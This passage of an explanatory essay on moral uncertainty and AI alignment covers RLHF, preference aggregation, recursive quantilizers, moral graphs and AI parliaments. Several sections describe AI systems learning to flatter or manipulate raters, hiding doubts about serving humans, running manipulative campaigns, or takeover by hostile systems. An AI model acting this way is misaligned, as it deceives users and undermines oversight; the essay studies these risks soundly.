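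Options that nobody can rank cause a different problem. If neither D nor E is better, choosing either may be reasonable. But let D+ again be D with a ban on one more cruel trap, and suppose D+ can't be ranked against E either. A society could exchange D+ for E, and later exchange E for D. It never exchanges a code for a worse one, but it ends up with D, which is definitely worse than D+. People who choose among unranked options therefore have to remember what they have already given up.

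### What it is worth to wait

Livia may also be able to keep the money while she thinks. MacAskill and colleagues call what she might gain from this the value of *moral information*. Suppose she is evenly divided between Theories 1 and 3, which on a common scale give the ward 10 and 0, the clinic 9 and 9, and the sanctuary 0 and 10. If she acts now, her best choice is the clinic, worth 9. If she could first find out which theory was correct, she would choose the ward or the sanctuary and get 10 either way, so finding out is worth 1.

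Without the clinic, acting now would be worth only 5, and finding out would be worth 5. Moral reflection is worth most when there is no good compromise. It is worth nothing if no answer would change her choice, and less than these figures if reflection only shifts her probabilities, as it usually does.

The calculation includes only the theories she has already thought of. She may have overlooked something, which is a further reason to prefer choices she can reverse, such as opening a sanctuary, over ones she can't, such as letting a species die out.

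Waiting also does harm, often to people other than those deciding. If a legislature in B postponed abolition until it worked out what people owe to animals, foreigners would remain enslaved while it debated a question that has no bearing on whether to free them.

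## What can a machine learn about values from comparisons alone?

A legislature can abolish slavery knowing only that C is better than B. AI developers rely on comparisons for a similar reason. They want a *language model*, a program that writes text in reply to a request, to give good answers, but they can't write down everything that makes an answer good. People can often say which of two answers is better, though. Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training these models, that people can usually do this long before they could write the better answer themselves.

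### From choices to scores

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person, called an annotator, chooses between them. Developers collect many such choices.
2. Developers train a second program, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score, so that the chosen answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones.
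3. They adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the way it wrote before.

Annotators' comparisons between answers are often easier to make and more reliable than direct scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of someone who may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can still choose confidently between two answers.

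To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, then:

**P(a is preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(a) − r(b))</sup>)**

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. When the scores are equal, the model predicts that people will choose each answer half the time. It predicts that they will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when its lead is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. Training starts from the observed choices and searches for the scores that make them most probable. If two-thirds of annotators choose a over b, the best-fitting lead is ln 2, or about 0.69.

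### What the scores leave open

A reward model trained on comparisons predicts preferences from the difference between two answers' scores. Scores of 0 and 1 predict that 73% of annotators will prefer the higher-scored answer, and so do scores of 100 and 101. Developers can therefore add the same number to every score without changing any prediction, however many comparisons they collect. If 73% of annotators prefer an answer defending moral code B to one defending moral code A, the model will score B's answer 1 point higher, but this doesn't show that either answer is good.

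The lead measures how reliably people choose one answer over the other, not how much the choice matters. If 99% of annotators prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, the lead is about 4.6. If 73% prefer an answer that mentions a drug's fatal side effect to one that leaves it out, the lead is only about 1. Someone maximising expected choiceworthiness therefore could not simply use these leads as the amounts the formula requires.

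It is doubtful that true scores even exist for the reward model to find. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) remarks that if comparisons are the only access to the scores, it is unclear whether any true numbers exist beyond the order of the answers. This would not be a problem for someone who ranks C above B and has no opinion about a perfect code.

Developers can supply a zero point by letting annotators reject an answer outright, as in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025). An answer then scores above zero if people would accept it more than half the time. This separates acceptable from unacceptable answers only by the annotators' standards, so citizens of B might well accept an answer that defends B.

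Scoring answers also rules out one side of the dispute over D and E. A reward model can't leave two answers unranked, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. Suppose annotators split evenly between D and E, and also between E and D+, the version of D that bans one more cruel trap, but 99% prefer D+ to D. No scores fit all three results, because if D and E have equal scores, D+ must lead both by the same amount. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores predict that 81% will prefer D+ to D, when 99% do, and that 68% will prefer D+ to E, when only half do. Some developers let annotators declare a tie, but a tie could mean either that they think the answers are equally good or that they can't rank them.

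### When annotators disagree

Suppose a user asks which of Livia's three gifts is best. Answer X recommends the hospital ward, Y the clinic and Z the animal sanctuary. Three equally large groups of annotators rank the answers as follows:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Each annotator is perfectly consistent. But two-thirds of them prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X, so the majorities form a cycle. To predict all three majorities, each answer would need a lead of ln 2 over the next, and the three leads would add up to about 2.08. But the leads around any cycle must add up to zero:

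**(r(X) − r(Y)) + (r(Y) − r(Z)) + (r(Z) − r(X)) = 0**

Dong, Yu and Poupart use the same sum in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) to show that no set of scores can fit such choices. The reward model comes closest by giving X, Y and Z equal scores, as it would if every annotator had chosen by tossing a coin.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that, if there are no ties, scores can agree with every majority only when there is no cycle, such as majorities preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In their simulation, about 6% of the possible mixtures of opinion about three answers produced a cycle. They also proved that if annotators draw their rankings at random, the probability of at least one cycle quickly approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. Moral opinions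 are less random than that, and even when there is a cycle among some answers, annotators can agree almost unanimously about others. For example, annotators who disagree about Livia's gifts may almost all prefer an answer that condemns slavery to one that defends it.

Disagreement causes trouble even without a cycle. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied *hidden context*, their term for anything that affects people's choices but isn't available to the reward model, such as who made each choice. They proved that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers as the Borda rule would, by the number of comparisons each one wins. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, then red, then green, and two rank red first, then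 green, then blue. Red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the highest score although most of the five rank blue first.

This gives annotators a reason to lie. If the three who prefer blue pretend to like red least, red's total falls to 4 and blue wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines one rule that removes this incentive, which is to pick one annotator at random and follow that person's preferences. But the annotator picked may have terrible preferences.

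Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and the other 20% gain 20. Mentioning the grant then benefits users by 3.2 units on average, but the reward model will score answers that mention it lower because four in five users prefer answers without it. If the poorer students gained only 2 units, mentioning the grant would leave users 0.4 units worse off on average. Users would make the same choices in both cases, so nobody could tell from those choices whether mentioning the grant does more good than harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, even unlimited comparisons of this kind can't always identify which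 option has the higher average benefit.

Comparisons can also hide how annotators disagree. Suppose half the annotators rank the gifts X, Y, Z and half rank them Z, Y, X. Every pair then splits evenly, but it would also split evenly if the annotators were spread equally over all six possible rankings. Nobody in the first population ranks the clinic (Y) first, while a third of the second population does. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that developers can't recover the different types of annotator from choices between pairs, and need rankings of at least three answers.

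### Other ways of combining the choices

Researchers have since asked how much these problems reduce the benefit to users and whether other methods would do better. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by dividing the best average benefit any model could give its users by the average benefit the trained model gives them. They call this ratio *distortion*, and a perfect method would score 1. They assume that each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a number β sets how closely choices track the user's real benefits. If β is 5, someone who values two answers at 0.6 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 chooses the better one 73% of the time.

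If each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least this much for some populations:

**(β / 2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−β</sup>)**

When β is 5, this is about 2.5, so the best possible model would do two and a half times as much good on average. RLHF can do much worse, because its worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with β under the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't claim that real models perform this badly.

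Their preferred alternative is *Nash learning from human feedback*, which doesn't use scores. Two language models compete, each trained to write answers that people would prefer to the other's. With the cycle of X, Y and Z, the best strategy is to give each answer a third of the time, which at least preserves the disagreement. But if a majority prefers one answer to every alternative, the best strategy is always to give that answer. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one answer beats its three rivals with only 53%, 52% and 51% of the choices, and the model would never give any other. If annotators came from a society with code B and a narrow majority supported it, the method would reproduce that majority's support for slavery.

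Other researchers keep the scores but require them to respect certain principles, such as that a should score higher than b if everybody prefers a. According to Dong and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that developers can guarantee this principle by giving some comparisons more weight. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a different construction that guarantees both this principle and several principles about majorities. These principles make the scores fairer to the annotators, but the annotators may still be mistaken or unrepresentative. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a model trained on the pooled choices of an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't follow society's preferences.

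More detailed features don't always help. Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model with few features loses information because it has to give the same score to answers whose features match, but that adding features produces more cycles that no scores can fit. In their experiments, which included people's ratings of jokes and sushi, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. This resembles choosing propositions for a measure of truthlikeness, since the ranking depends partly on which differences the features capture.

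### Asking for facts and asking for judgements

The annotators' answers also depend on the question. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues tested whether people who report the facts relevant to a rule reach the same results as people who judge whether someone broke it. They wrote four simple rules, on office and school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartments and comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, so the dog rule, for example, prohibited dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive.

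The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each rule and recruited 3,373 people online in the United States and Canada. One group said whether each of three features was present in an item, without seeing the rule. If a person reported any of the three, the researchers counted that as a judgment that the item violated the rule. Another group read the rule, said whether the item violated it, and gave their reasons. Twenty people in each group assessed each item.

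Logically, the two methods should give the same results, but the answers from people who reported only facts produced more violations under every rule. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, people judging violations were also less likely to say the feature was present. The gap remained when the researchers told a third group what the descriptions were for, such as whether a dog would suit a small indoor space.

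Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each set of answers and tested how well they predicted people's direct judgements. The models trained on factual answers were less accurate and more often predicted a violation where people saw none. Their accuracy fell by as much as it would from corrupting 20–40% of the training answers or throwing away 50–95% of the data.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because they worry more about a false accusation than about a false description. They treat the direct judgements as the correct answers, which makes sense if the aim is to reproduce human decisions. But if a dog really is large, the people who said it didn't break the rule may have misapplied the rule. Since the researchers supplied the rules, the experiment couldn't show whether people can tell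 a good rule from a bad one.

Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that developers publish the questions they asked annotators and test models on the kind of judgement the models will have to make. Hadfield, a co-author of the study, acknowledges in *Can AI be better trained?* that collecting such judgements carefully will cost more.

### Preferring and judging better

RLHF usually starts by asking annotators which answer they prefer, a question even further from morality. A diner can prefer steak while believing that lentils are the morally better choice, and a slave owner can prefer B while admitting that C is better. Someone who judges that C is better, and not merely by their own standards, is making a claim that their preferences could conflict with.

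An annotator's choice may not show what she prefers. Lambert notes that people's choices change over time and with how the options are presented. A single score also combines honesty and harmlessness with tone, length and taste, so an answer can win because it is kinder to the victims of slavery or because it is shorter. Lambert also calls it an open question whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values. If they follow instructions, we learn more from their choices about what the developer wants than about what the annotators believe is right.

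Expressivists may see a smaller gap between preferences and moral judgements, but they don't count every preference as a moral judgement. Blackburn would also want to know whether the preference would survive improvements in the annotator's outlook, and one choice between two answers doesn't show that.

Developers could ask annotators which answer is *morally* better. This would give them comparative moral judgements, which are closer to what they need, but the formula would still treat those judgements in the same way. If 90% of annotators in B said that an answer defending B was morally better than one defending C, the first answer would get a lead of about 2.2, and more judgements from the same population would only make that figure more precise.

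Siththaranjan and colleagues measured what happens when developers mix different questions. They used a public data set in which annotators chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They trained reward models on each half and on both together. Then they tested them on requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and on ordinary requests:

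| Training choices | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model was trained without information about which question each annotator had answered, and it scored the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues then tried reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer, and marked answers down when the range was wide. The best of these scored the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time and matched people's judgments of helpfulness 66.2% of the time. So the annotators' choices contained some evidence of a conflict between helpfulness and avoiding harm, which a single score had hidden.

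These were small tests of reward models in 2023. It is harder to trace how annotators' choices affect the chatbots that companies sell, because companies rarely publish those choices or the detailed instructions behind them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a finished model reflects what the company asked its annotators to reward.

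## How could an AI system pursue a moral aim that nobody can fully state?

A model that learned the moral choices of B's citizens perfectly would learn to defend slavery. To do better, it would have to treat its teachers' judgements as fallible evidence about what is right, even though nobody can fully state what is right. The AI researcher Abram Demski calls this task *learning normativity*, where normativity means roughly what people try to convey with the word "should".

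Demski's main example is language. Children learn English from people who make mistakes, and no linguist has a complete list of its rules. Yet children learn to tell mistakes from correct usage, and some end up writing better than the people who taught them. Demski wants a machine that could similarly learn what people should do.

Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy, who reviewed Demski's proposal in 2021, objected that language has no single correct usage. For example, journalists must treat facts differently from novelists, and readers of different genres will believe different things. A machine that wrote better than people would be meeting many separate standards rather than coming closer to one. If morality is like this, a system could get better at advising parents and at advising judges without approaching any complete moral code.

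### Feedback that may be wrong

In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski explains what such a learner would need. He assumes that no feedback is perfect, so people should be able to tell the system how sure they are, and the system should be able to reinterpret what they told it earlier. Suppose a thousand slave owners in B say that enslaving foreigners is harmless, and the system later learns that owners are unreliable judges of slavery. An ordinary reward model would need many new comparisons to outweigh the old ones. A system that could reinterpret feedback would discount all thousand answers at once.

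Demski also assumes that there is no perfect *loss function*, the formula that measures during training how far a system is from what its developers want. A system that pursues a slightly wrong formula very effectively can do great harm. A common response is to leave the system uncertain about people's values and let it learn them from what people do, but the rule it uses to infer values from behaviour may also be wrong. If it learns that rule, it needs another rule for learning it, and so on. People can give useful feedback on only the first few of these levels, so Demski wants the system to learn at all of them together and apply what it learns at one level to the others.

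His other main requirement is feedback on how the system reaches its answers. Suppose developers train a system to win people's approval. The most accurate way to predict approval is to model everything that causes it, including flattery and manipulation. Correcting individual answers won't remove this way of thinking, because a system that thinks this way also predicts the corrections. People therefore need some way to tell the system that it is reasoning badly even when its answers look good.

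We judge people's moral reasoning in a similar way. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik imagine someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes. The donation is good, but the donor has not responded properly to the situation, unlike someone who gives because people are dying. They also think "it maximised the reward" is a poor justification for what a machine does.

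When people delete a bad way of thinking from a system, the system has to generalise from the deletion to similar ways of thinking. Suppose the system considers four hypotheses about what people want, two of which recommend flattery, and gives each a probability of 0.25. If someone deletes one of those two, the other three rise to 0.33 each, so the remaining flattering hypothesis becomes more probable. Developers could add a second program to generalise from deletions, but nothing would supervise that program.

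### Recursive quantilizers

Demski offered a proof of concept based on the *quantilizer*, a program that relies only partly on its own scores. It needs a source of options that are unlikely to be catastrophic, a way to score them, and a fraction *p*. It picks an option at random from the top-scoring fraction *p* instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

For example, suppose Livia asks which gift to make, and the source consists of answers that careful human advisers might give. One in 10,000 of these would be disastrous, and *p* is one tenth. Even if the scoring is so bad that it puts every disastrous answer at the top, the chance of choosing one is at most:

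**(1/10,000) / (1/10) = 1/1,000**

A program that always chose the highest-scoring answer would give a disastrous one whenever it could find one.

This protection is only as good as the source, the scoring and the fraction, and someone has to specify all three. Demski proposed that quantilizers should select these as well:

1. Each candidate is a package containing a way of scoring packages, a source of packages, a fraction, and an answer to the user's question.
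2. The system draws three packages at random from a starting mix.
3. It takes the scoring from the first, the source from the second and the fraction from the third, and uses them to select a new package.
4. It repeats this until it has a new mix of packages, and then starts again from the new mix.
5. It stops when another round would leave the mix unchanged. It then draws a package and gives the user that package's answer.

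Each new package comes from three earlier ones, so a package produced after ten rounds depends on 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, draws from the starting mix. People can comment on an answer, a way of scoring answers, or a way of choosing between scoring methods. The system uses all these comments to revise its beliefs about which starting mix is best.

A mix may stop changing and still be terrible. In a much simpler version, suppose a new package condemns slavery whenever at least two of the three packages it comes from do. If a share *x* of the packages condemn slavery, the share in the next round is 3*x*² − 2*x*³. If the share starts at 60%, it rises to 65%, then 72%, and approaches 100%. If it starts at 40%, it falls to 35%, then 28%, and approaches zero. Both mixes settle, as Livia and Marcus each reached an equilibrium, and the starting share determines which moral view takes over.

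### Who checks the first step?

Demski identified two main failures in his proposal. The first is that the system can't really reinterpret feedback. Someone has to decide how a comment about an answer changes the system's beliefs about packages, and that translation is then fixed. Even if the system later learns a better way to understand people, it still processes their comments the old way.

The second failure comes from the starting mix, which may contain packages that would harm people and that select harmless-looking successors with hidden faults. The original packages disappear after a few rounds, so people who examine the final mix can't give feedback on them. People can delete harmful packages from the starting mix one at a time, but the system won't learn to recognise similar ones. Demski considered allowing only starting mixes that are already stable, so that harmful packages could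 not disappear. But he did not know how to find such mixes without running programs that might be harmful.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubts that people can give good feedback at high levels of abstraction, because in general discussions they often overlook things that would be obvious in a particular case. Someone may endorse the rule "trust the people with the most experience of a practice" and see the problem only when they realise that it favours slave owners. Shah also thinks that feedback at every level may be unnecessary, since a system with a reasonable idea of what it means to be helpful and to accept correction might do well enough. He prefers another of Demski's aims, which is to build a system that does as well as the limits of human reasoning allow.

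That aim makes sense if there is a moral standard but it is unknown. It also makes sense if there are several standards or none, but in that case people who begin with different values may end up with different systems, and nothing would make one of those systems the right one.

Richard Pettigrew proposes a way to decide without a fixed set of values. When someone's values will change, he recommends that she use a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. Suppose saving 15% of her income is worth 3 to her past self, 6 to her present self and 10 to her future self, while saving 10% is worth 7, 9 and 4. With equal weights she should save 10%, but if her future self counts for half and the others for a quarter each, she should save 15%. Pettigrew's method doesn't require later values to be better, though. If someone expects to become a defender of slavery, she has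 to give that future self some weight too.

Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms consider two people who want the same thing, such as the last biscuit, when there is no fact about whose pleasure would be greater. Each starts with their own exchange rate between the two people's pleasures, and they adjust these rates until they agree. The result is a convention that could have been different. This procedure works without a moral standard, but two slave traders could also use it to agree on how to divide their profits, without giving the slaves any say.

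### Asking which value is wiser

Researchers have also tried to collect judgements of moral improvement directly. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) gave a representative sample of 500 Americans three deliberately divisive questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do.

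A chatbot interviewed each participant about what mattered in answering the question. It tried to get past slogans such as "pro-life" by asking about choices the participants had made and what they had paid attention to. It then wrote each value on a card. One card was about helping the girl make her own choice without pushing an agenda, and another was about helping her find people with more life experience. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser for that question. These judgements form a *moral graph*, a network in which each link runs from one value to another that people consider wiser in a particular situation.

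Klingefjord and colleagues count one value as wiser than another for a person if, once she has learned to choose by the first, she no longer needs the second. This might be because the first captures what was important about the second, or because it balances it against other things that matter. For example, someone who wants to be honest may first try to say everything she thinks, and later learn to say what the listener needs to know. The definition does not mention a perfect value, so it fits comparative moral truth well. It can also leave values unranked. Someone who has learned to care about distant strangers may still need her concern for animals, in which case neither value is wiser.

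Klingefjord and colleagues chose this method over averaging people's values because an average would miss what only some people have learned. They report that the values of people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had named these women as experts. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest.

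These figures are encouraging for a method that people have to accept, but they measure satisfaction, not moral improvement. Marcus could judge that loyalty to citizens is wiser than concern for everyone because he thinks it captures what was important about that concern. A sample drawn only from B's citizens might agree with him. The majority's judgements could also form a cycle, as they can when annotators compare answers. The researchers built the graph but left training a model on it to later work, so the experiment couldn't show whether such a model would behave better.

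The Meaning Alignment Institute, which ran the project, has since extended its ideas from chatbots to companies and public institutions in a programme called *full-stack alignment*.

### Learning from moral history

The moral graph records what people think at one time. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to teach models how moral views change. They were worried about *value lock-in*, in which AI systems learn the moral mistakes of their time and then reinforce those mistakes in their users.

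Suppose 60% of a society supports code B, and everyone consults a model that gives the majority's answer. If a tenth of the remaining dissenters adopt that answer each year, dissent falls from 40% to about 14% in ten years, even if nobody hears a new argument for B. A survey would then find about 86% support, which could look like people converging on the truth.

Qiu and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. For each of the nine centuries, they trained two versions of Llama 3, a language model made by Meta, to stand in for people of the time. They measured the values of each model with 5,104 questions and summarised the answers as scores on 19 dimensions. They then set three tasks:

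- **Follow:** keep an AI system's values close to those of each century as it passes.
- **Predict:** move the system's values towards those of later centuries.
- **Coevolve:** do the same for the simulated people, who now also learn from the AI system's answers.

One method retrained the system on each century's preferences. Others first tried to forecast future preferences. One version extended the latest change at the same rate for two more centuries. The researchers tested the methods with RLHF and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The table gives each method's best score. Higher scores are better, but scores on different tasks aren't comparable.

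| Task | Training | Without forecasting | Forecasting two centuries ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | RLHF | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Follow | DPO | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Predict | RLHF | 23.3 | 29.5 |
| Predict | DPO | 31.7 | 30.1 |
| Coevolve | RLHF | 38.6 | Failed |
| Coevolve | DPO | 36.7 | 39.0 |

Forecasting helped in three of the six comparisons. In the failed case, training damaged the model so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive". Almost all the texts were in English, and the historical models only partly reflected the known changes in values. One likely reason is that Llama 3 had already learned from a great deal of modern text.

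A deeper problem is that the project measures progress by closeness to the values of later centuries. If a society moved from C back to B and stayed there, a system that predicted the change would score well. Qiu and colleagues avoided assuming which direction was better so that nobody could build their own moral views into the measure. As a result, it measures only moral change, and we need a further reason to think the change was an improvement.

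A forecast of people's moral views also leaves out the arguments that changed them. According to *AI working within norms, AI working on norms*, AI researchers too often treat questions without agreed answers as matters of taste, and train models only to reproduce the range of opinions. In one of the essay's examples, a client asks her therapist whether to leave her partner, and the therapist replies that she could leave or stay, without giving her the reasons she wanted. The other example is the literary canon, which changed partly because feminist and postcolonial critics argued that it excluded important work, and those arguments changed the standards for judging books. On this view, an AI system should help people examine and revise their standards as well as apply them. This might also reduce lock-in, provided the system doesn't win every argument just by being more persuasive.

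### Telling a machine to be good

Developers could avoid both surveys and history by instructing a system to do whatever is morally right. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, call this an *indirect normative target*. It uses a description, such as "whatever the true moral theory endorses", to pick out the right values without listing them. They distinguish it from aiming at what people want, at what some procedure such as a vote selects, or at a stated moral principle such as benefiting all sentient beings.

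The indirect target is attractive if there is one moral standard and nobody knows it. If there are several true moralities, the instruction doesn't determine which to follow, and if there are none, it gives the system nothing to follow. A vote or a survey of preferences produces a result in all three cases. But if there is a moral truth, the result may be wrong, as a vote among B's citizens would probably be.

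Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, warns that developers often choose between these cases without noticing. Someone who assumes there are no moral facts may conclude that people can't be mistaken about their own values, so it is safe to give them whatever they want. Dai thinks nobody is justified in being that confident, because philosophers have not settled what values are.

Dai also worries that competition for status can push moral views to extremes while the people involved feel they are making progress. His example is respect for parents in China, which became increasingly demanding until people praised as exemplary someone who had cut off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent. If obedient AI systems gave people with values like these enormous power, he thinks the result could be as bad as a takeover by hostile AI systems.

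A person can share this worry without believing in a single moral truth. Even if careful reflection could lead to several equally good moral views, some ways of reflecting are clearly bad, such as listening only to people who flatter you. But the outcomes people fear most, such as AI systems killing or enslaving everyone, are wrong by almost any moral standard in use. Developers can forbid them without settling what morality is, much as people can rank C above B. Dai's warning applies mainly to the many decisions on which the standards disagree.

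Dai sees a further conflict between good philosophy and obedience. If we should be uncertain about ethics, an AI system that reasons well can't be certain that it ought to serve humans. Training it to be certain might damage its reasoning or teach it to hide its doubts. One possible answer is to have some systems study moral philosophy without acting on it, while others carry out instructions. It is an open question whether these roles could be kept separate.

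### Requiring several systems to agree

Dale and Saad focus on evolutionary debunking arguments, which might change a system's values. These arguments, such as Street's, hold that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs without regard to their truth. An engineer who accepts the strongest version has no good reason to give a system her own values. Telling it to follow the true moral theory doesn't solve the problem, because her belief that it should do so is also one of her values.

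If developers teach an AI system that people's preference for their own species is a product of evolution and so deserves no weight, it might apply the same reasoning to love of friends and family and conclude that such love doesn't matter either. It might even look for arguments for replacing its current values with ones that are easier to satisfy.

Dale and Saad think a system should be able to respond to debunking arguments but should err towards changing its values too little, because wrongly rejecting a good argument leaves people with a moral mistake they may correct later, while wrongly accepting a bad one may make a safe, powerful system dangerous. People must also be able to correct the system, and it must be cheap enough that developers don't choose an unsafe alternative.

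To meet these conditions, they propose a parliament made up of AI systems with different training or moral outlooks, rather than the imaginary delegates in Newberry and Ord's moral parliament. The AI systems could act only through votes that most or all of them supported. The hope is that an argument that misleads one member won't mislead the others.

Dale and Saad suggest testing a "parliament" made up of three copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. One would reason as a utilitarian, one as a believer in strict moral duties, and one as a defender of common sense. The researchers would give them invented evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was imaginary. If the rule required unanimity, the parliament would pass the test as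 long as at least one member voted against the killing.

The protection depends on the members making different mistakes. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly voting to kill and their errors are independent, the chance that all three do is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. But if the errors come from a shared flaw, the chance could be as high as one in ten. Three copies of the same model may well share flaws, even if instructed to argue from different moral theories.

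Requiring agreement also makes good changes harder. If each member has a 60% chance of supporting a justified reform, and their votes are independent, all three will support it only 22% of the time. Dale and Saad accept a bias towards inaction because people can usually correct a failure to act later. This is reasonable when the alternative is a catastrophe, but inaction can also do harm. In a society with code B, a parliament with one member who defended slavery could never vote to abolish it.

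The parliament can operate whether there is one unknown moral standard, several or none, because its members only have to agree on what to do. But someone still has to choose the members. If they were three slave owners with different theories of property, their diversity would not help the slaves.

### Following instructions instead

Some people think developers can avoid most of these problems by building systems that simply do what their users ask. A very capable system would understand instructions in ordinary language and recognize what the user would obviously not want. Nobody would have to tell it what is ultimately good, so its developers would not have to decide whether there is one moral standard, several or none.

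Following one person's preferences seems adequate for small tasks. Dale and Saad say there may be nothing wrong with a personal assistant that does this, if its owner is the only person it can significantly affect. They think a system that could shape humanity's whole future should not depend on one person's whims. Systems that act for companies or governments fall between these extremes, and deciding whose instructions count is already a moral question for them.

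Klingefjord and colleagues object that an AI system can do harm by obeying its user, even when nobody intends harm. Suppose each party in an election asks its system to win votes. Competition may push the systems to run more and more manipulative campaigns, until voters can no longer tell what is true. Each system has done what its user asked, even though most of the users would have preferred a less manipulative election.

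Obedience also leaves moral mistakes uncorrected. If a citizen of B asked an obedient system to find foreigners who had escaped from slavery, it would help him. If its developers made it refuse, they would be relying on their own moral judgement that C is better than B. A system that only follows instructions cannot make that judgement.
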